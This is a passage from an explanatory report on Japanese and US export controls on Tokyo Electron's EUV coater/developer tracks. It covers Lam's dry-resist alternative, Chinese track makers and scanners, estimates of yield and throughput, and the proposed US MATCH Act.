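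That option requires a continuing relationship with the importer. Under METI's 2025 notice, an exporter can show this with, for instance, six export licences for the same importer within a year, either already obtained or expected. A Chinese company buying its first EUV track from TEL would be unlikely to meet that test unless TEL also sold it other licensed equipment.

Nishimura stressed that the measure was not an embargo and that METI could approve an export if it saw no risk of military use. Exporters may struggle to provide evidence of this. CISTEC pointed out that a coater/developer never becomes part of a weapon, so the exporter would have to find out where the finished chips go. Chinese data laws can prevent customers from sharing that information. CISTEC asked METI to publish a list of companies that exporters should avoid, so that they would not have to investigate every customer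 on their own.

Japanese law does not generally restrict the re-export of a track that has left Japan under a licence. According to Hogan Lovells, METI can ask the exporter to agree to report a later transfer, and decides case by case whether the transfer needs an application. A chipmaker in a third country might therefore resell an EUV track without a new Japanese licence, unless METI had attached conditions to the original sale. The new owner would still depend on spare parts and software from Japan, which TEL would need a licence to export.

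### The matching US entry

The United States also added EUV coater/developers to its control list, in a change that took effect on 17 November 2023, nearly four months after the Japanese ordinance. Its October 2022 list of restricted chipmaking equipment, entry 3B090, had focused on deposition machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) removed that entry, moved its contents into the existing entries 3B001 and 3B002, and added other types of equipment to them.

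The matching US entry, 3B001.n, covers equipment designed for coating, depositing, baking or developing photoresist formulated for EUV lithography. It names almost the same operations as the Japanese item and also has no performance threshold. The US licence requirement for the newly added equipment covers fewer destinations than Japan's, applying only to Macau and a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. US rules reach further in other ways, covering re-exports and transfers within China and restricting some work by American citizens and residents for Chinese chipmakers.

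Both governments acted before the Wassenaar members had agreed on the new items. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was anticipating an agreement, and Nishimura said Japan would work towards one. CISTEC doubted that the members would agree easily, because Russia is one of them.

### Amendments since 2023

METI has revised its chip controls several times, but it did not change the EUV track item in 2024 or in the amendment that took effect on 28 May 2025. The licensing rules for EUV tracks also stayed the same in 2025.

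The 2025 amendment did add controls on related equipment. One new item covers instruments that measure, after development or etching, how accurately one layer of a chip lines up with the layer beneath. It applies to instruments precise to 0.5 nm or better if they are designed to fit inside a track or can switch wavelengths quickly. METI's definition of a track includes those for older lithography, so such an instrument needs a licence even if it goes into an immersion track. Other additions cover EUV masks, machines that reshape EUV patterns after printing, and upgrades that make immersion scanners more accurate or productive.

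METI amended its licensing procedures again in a notice of 14 November 2025, most of which took effect on 14 February 2026. No 2026 change to the EUV track item or its licensing is known.

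## Could anyone make EUV chips without Tokyo Electron's tracks?

A chipmaker probably could, but none has disclosed making a whole EUV chip in volume without Tokyo Electron's tracks. Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, sells equipment that coats and develops EUV layers without liquids, and at least one memory maker has chosen it for production. Chinese companies make tracks for older lithography, and a determined state could probably adapt them for EUV. But China lacks EUV scanners. ASML has never received a Dutch licence to sell them there, so withholding EUV tracks adds very little to that ban for now.

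### Lam's dry resist

Lam's Aether process replaces the spin coater with a deposition chamber. A vapour containing a metal compound enters the chamber, reacts with a second gas and leaves a solid film on the wafer. After exposure, a reactive gas or plasma turns the unwanted parts of the film into vapour, which a pump removes. De Silva, Haider and colleagues (2024) describe Lam's resist as a metal-oxide resist that is negative-tone, meaning that the exposed areas stay on the wafer and the rest is removed. In tin-based resists of this type, EUV light breaks organic groups away from the tin atoms, and the exposed material then links into a tougher network of tin and oxygen.

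Dry development avoids line collapse because no liquid dries between the lines. De Silva and colleagues also point out that the process needs no organic solvents.

The memory maker that chose Aether will use it to form underlayers and resist films and to develop the resist, according to TipRanks' *Lam Research's Aether selected by leading memory manufacturer*. Those are most of a track's jobs, but the wafer must also be cooled to the scanner's temperature and have a clean back and edge before exposure, and it must be baked afterward. Lam could build hot plates and chill plates into its own equipment, or the chipmaker could keep a simplified track beside the scanner. If TEL supplied that track, it would still have a role in dry-resist production, though a smaller one.

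Lam says Aether improves both sensitivity and resolution. *Lam Research's Aether tech chosen for advanced DRAM production* reports that Lam also claims lower energy use and five to ten times less chemical use than wet processing. These figures come from Lam, which sells Aether, and the chemical saving doesn't establish the cost per wafer or the number of defects.

Lam's dry photoresist process has some outside support from imec, which qualified it for printing logic wiring at a 28 nm pitch in a single exposure, for chips of the 2 nm generation and beyond, according to TechPowerUp's *Lam Research Establishes 28nm Pitch in High-Resolution Patterning Through Dry Photoresist Technology*. TEL's newer rinse was meant to work at even finer pitches, so the imec result does not show that wet processing has reached its limit.

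### From trials to production

Lam introduced dry resist in 2020 and worked on it with ASML and imec. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix later chose it as a "development tool of record" for two steps in making advanced DRAM, the main working memory of computers, Semiconductor Digest reported. In January 2025 Lam announced that an unnamed leading memory manufacturer had made Aether the "production tool of record" for its most advanced DRAM. This meant the customer had approved the equipment for making chips to sell.

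Lam then made two more agreements, according to 3DTested. In September 2025 it signed a cross-licensing deal with the Japanese resist maker JSR and its subsidiary Inpria, which makes metal-oxide resists. In March 2026 it began a five-year research programme with IBM on logic chips for High-NA EUV. Only the DRAM selection concerns production so far, and it doesn't show how many machines the customer bought or how many layers they process.

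TEL's claim to 100 per cent of the market for EUV coater/developers can remain literally true even if a factory sends some of its EUV wafers through Lam's Aether, because TEL can class Aether as deposition and etching equipment. But that definition of a coater/developer is too narrow for judging whether a chipmaker can do without TEL. Once Aether is in production, TEL no longer coats and develops every commercial EUV layer. TEL's loss is probably small so far, because a DRAM chip has only a few EUV layers, far fewer than an advanced logic chip.

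Dry resist also doesn't help China do without Tokyo Electron's tracks, because Lam is subject to American export controls and both the Japanese and US export-control entries cover dry-resist equipment.

### TEL's wet alternative

TEL is competing for the same layers by using metal-oxide resists that a track can spin on as a liquid. TEL's Onitsuka argues that spin-on processing should be productive enough for volume manufacturing. Metal-oxide resist also withstands etching better than polymer resist, so the film can be thinner, which makes the resist lines shorter and less likely to topple.

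In Onitsuka's tests, a new wet development process kept pillars in a hexagonal pattern with a 36 nm pitch from collapsing and raised sensitivity to EUV light by 25 per cent. If sensitivity is the inverse of dose, that would cut a 30 millijoule dose to 24 and shorten the exposure by a fifth. It would also leave 16 photons per square nanometre instead of 20, which would raise the random variation by about 12 per cent unless the chemistry compensates. Other changes improved straight lines. New underlayers and a better-matched etch reduced defects at a 32 nm pitch, and adjusted illumination helped at 28 nm.

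Kato says another of TEL's development methods, ESPERT, sharpens the chemical boundary between exposed and unexposed resist. This leaves less residue in the gaps, so fewer neighbouring lines join up to form bridge defects. It also keeps the sides of the lines vertical, which limits breaks. Kato compared ESPERT with conventional development, which is a fair baseline for a TEL customer but doesn't help a customer choose between TEL and Lam. The promised cut in coating defects on the new track planned for Kumamoto has the same limitation, since the baseline is presumably TEL's current model.

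A chipmaker choosing between the two would want defect counts for both on the same pattern, at the same dose and after the same etch. Without such a comparison, Lam's production win is better evidence than either company's laboratory results, though it comes from only one customer.

### Chinese tracks

Kingsemi, of Shenyang, is China's best-known track maker. It sells tracks for older wavelengths and unveiled one for ArF immersion in December 2022. ACM Research, which is listed in the United States but does most of its business through Shanghai, entered the market in 2022 with an ArF track. In 2025 it added one for 248 nm lithography, which it rates at more than 300 wafers an hour. Neither company has announced that a chipmaker has qualified its tracks for EUV.

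A rating of 300 wafers an hour would be more than enough for an EUV scanner, and a maker can increase throughput by adding hot plates and spin modules. Keeping dozens of modules clean and closely matched for months is harder, and the throughput figure in a brochure doesn't measure that.

Kawai, TEL's chief executive, argued in June 2025 that the company was widening its lead. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for EUV, because TEL's engineers can learn from working production lines, which Chinese engineers lack. In immersion lithography, however, Chinese track makers are getting more practice. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion scanners for limited commercial use, and each scanner needs a track. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*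 (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at still only five lithography machines a year, against 130 for ASML.

### How close is China to an EUV scanner?

China's EUV prototype had made no chips by August 2026, according to James. Engineers in Shenzhen reportedly completed the machine in early 2025, and the government is said to want working chips from it by 2028. In October 2026, Jo judged in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that China was still far behind.

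One measure of the distance is the power of the light source. That month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV source and claimed that 90 per cent of it was Chinese-made. ASML's production scanners have sources of 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the Langdao Silex source three to five years from mass production, or between late 2029 and late 2031. It isn't clear whether the Shenzhen project will use it.

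Until a Chinese scanner works, a Chinese factory has no use for an EUV track except in research, so the export control on tracks mainly blocks a purchase that few would want to make. If Chinese companies finish a usable scanner before a usable track, the control could delay production until the track is ready, but it delays nothing if they finish both at about the same time. By Li's estimate they have at least three years to prepare, and a track is a much simpler machine than an EUV scanner.

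Foreign parts can also end up in Chinese machines. The leading Chinese immersion scanner uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Diverting a few tracks, or their hot plates, would presumably be no harder.

### Would a worse track be good enough?

A commercial chipmaker needs a track that keeps up with a very expensive scanner and loses few wafers. A government that wants a limited supply of chips for military or strategic use could accept a slower track that loses more wafers. No public test shows how a Chinese track performs with EUV resist, so the estimates below are inferences.

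Speed would hardly matter at first. Suppose an ASML scanner with a 250-watt source handles 150 wafers an hour, or one every 24 seconds, and spends half of that time exposing. With a 15-watt source and the same optics and dose, the exposure would take 200 seconds instead of 12, and output would fall to about 17 wafers an hour. If each wafer occupies a hot plate for 120 seconds, the number of plates in use for the post-exposure bake is

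17 × 120 / 3600 ≈ 0.6.

One plate would be enough, compared with seven for the 200-wafer cluster described earlier. Using a single plate also removes one of the hardest problems in building a track, which is matching the plates to each other.

Dirt is a bigger obstacle. A simple model of chip yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random, so that the share of working chips is

Y = exp(−n d A),

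where n is the number of EUV layers, d the number of fatal defects per square centimetre that the track adds to each layer, and A the area of the chip. Take 15 layers and a track that adds 0.02 defects per square centimetre each time. A chip of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of 74 per cent. A large AI processor of 8 square centimetres would have a yield of 9 per cent, or about six working chips from a wafer that holds 65. Halving the defects would raise that to 30 per cent.

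A 9 per cent yield would be ruinous for a company, but a state might accept it. At 17 exposures an hour, one scanner running continuously could complete the EUV layers of about 9,900 wafers a year, enough for some 60,000 large processors. That is an upper limit, because it ignores breakdowns and every other cause of failure. Designers could improve the yield by switching off faulty parts of a chip or joining several small chips in one package.

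Poor temperature control would be a bigger problem than occasional particles. A particle ruins one chip, but a hot plate that is a degree off changes line widths across the whole wafer, and making more wafers doesn't help. With enough testing, engineers could correct for a plate's errors by adjusting the scanner's dose, as long as those errors stay the same every time.

China could also convert tracks it bought for ArF lithography, since TEL's Pro Z platform handles both ArF and EUV and the sequence of steps is the same. A converted machine would need finer filters for the thinner film, a rinse that prevents pattern collapse, a link to the Chinese scanner and, for metal-oxide resist, extra cleaning modules. None of this looks impossible for engineers who already maintain such tracks. They would probably have to work without TEL's help, because TEL would need a licence to supply controlled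 parts or know-how. They would also still need EUV resist, which comes mainly from Japanese companies.

### What refusal could cost Japan

TEL would lose almost nothing by refusing to sell EUV tracks to China, where no factory has a production EUV scanner to connect them to. But China accounted for roughly two-fifths of TEL's ¥2.43 trillion in sales in the year to March 2025, or about ¥1 trillion. That covers etching, deposition and cleaning machines as well as tracks for older lithography, and is more than three times the ¥300 billion a year that TEL plans to spend on research and development. If a dispute over EUV tracks spread to these products, TEL could have less to spend on the research that keeps it ahead.

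China put trade pressure on Japan in early 2026. On 6 January its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and to anyone else who would use them to strengthen Japan's armed forces. The ministry linked the ban to remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking. Japan's export control on tracks was by then two and a half years old, and there is no evidence that it prompted either step. But the episode gives Japan reason to expect a response if it openly uses chip equipment to put pressure on China.

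### The MATCH Act

The United States may make some of the decision for Japan. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would press allies to copy American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. Lawmakers introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The original bill would bar sales of deep-ultraviolet scanners anywhere in China and restrict five named Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

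Most of the debate has been about scanners. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese scanner makers Nikon and Canon as leading targets. But *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), proposed in June, would add to the annual defence bill a version of the measure that also covers tracks. Its list of "key chokepoint" equipment includes at least everything in US control entry 3B001 as it stood on 1 January 2026. The version of that entry in the Federal Register (2023) covers EUV tracks, so TEL's would be on the list unless a later revision of the entry removed them.

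Japan would have 240 days from enactment to adopt equivalent controls, and the US commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. METI now decides each application on its merits, whereas the amendment calls for a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse unless the exporter shows good reason to approve. If Japan did not adopt that standard, the United States would impose the controls itself, for instance by restricting the American components in Japanese machines.

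The larger effect would be on the immersion tracks that TEL has already installed in China. Baumgartner's text also restricts supplies to any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, including logic chips of the 16/14 nm generation or finer, which Chinese factories can make with immersion scanners. The restriction applies to any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, or chips presumed to come from American technology or equipment. It would almost certainly cover a modern track, which has many electronic controllers.

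Servicing would also need a licence, under the same presumption of denial. Servicing is defined to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates and advice on adjusting a process, so it would cover TEL's remote monitoring service. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt for as long as they remain foreign-owned.

Congress may finally vote on different wording. In late November Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) described a 150-day deadline, as in the original bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the link to the defence bill had made adoption much more likely, and that removing it was the government's main priority. The Act was still a proposal on 4 December, when People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported that the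 Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called it "extremely unwise".

If the servicing rule became law, Chinese factories would have to maintain their TEL tracks themselves or replace them. Kingsemi and ACM Research would probably gain customers and production experience, but the June text would also cut off Chinese equipment makers, including Kingsemi, from many foreign components.
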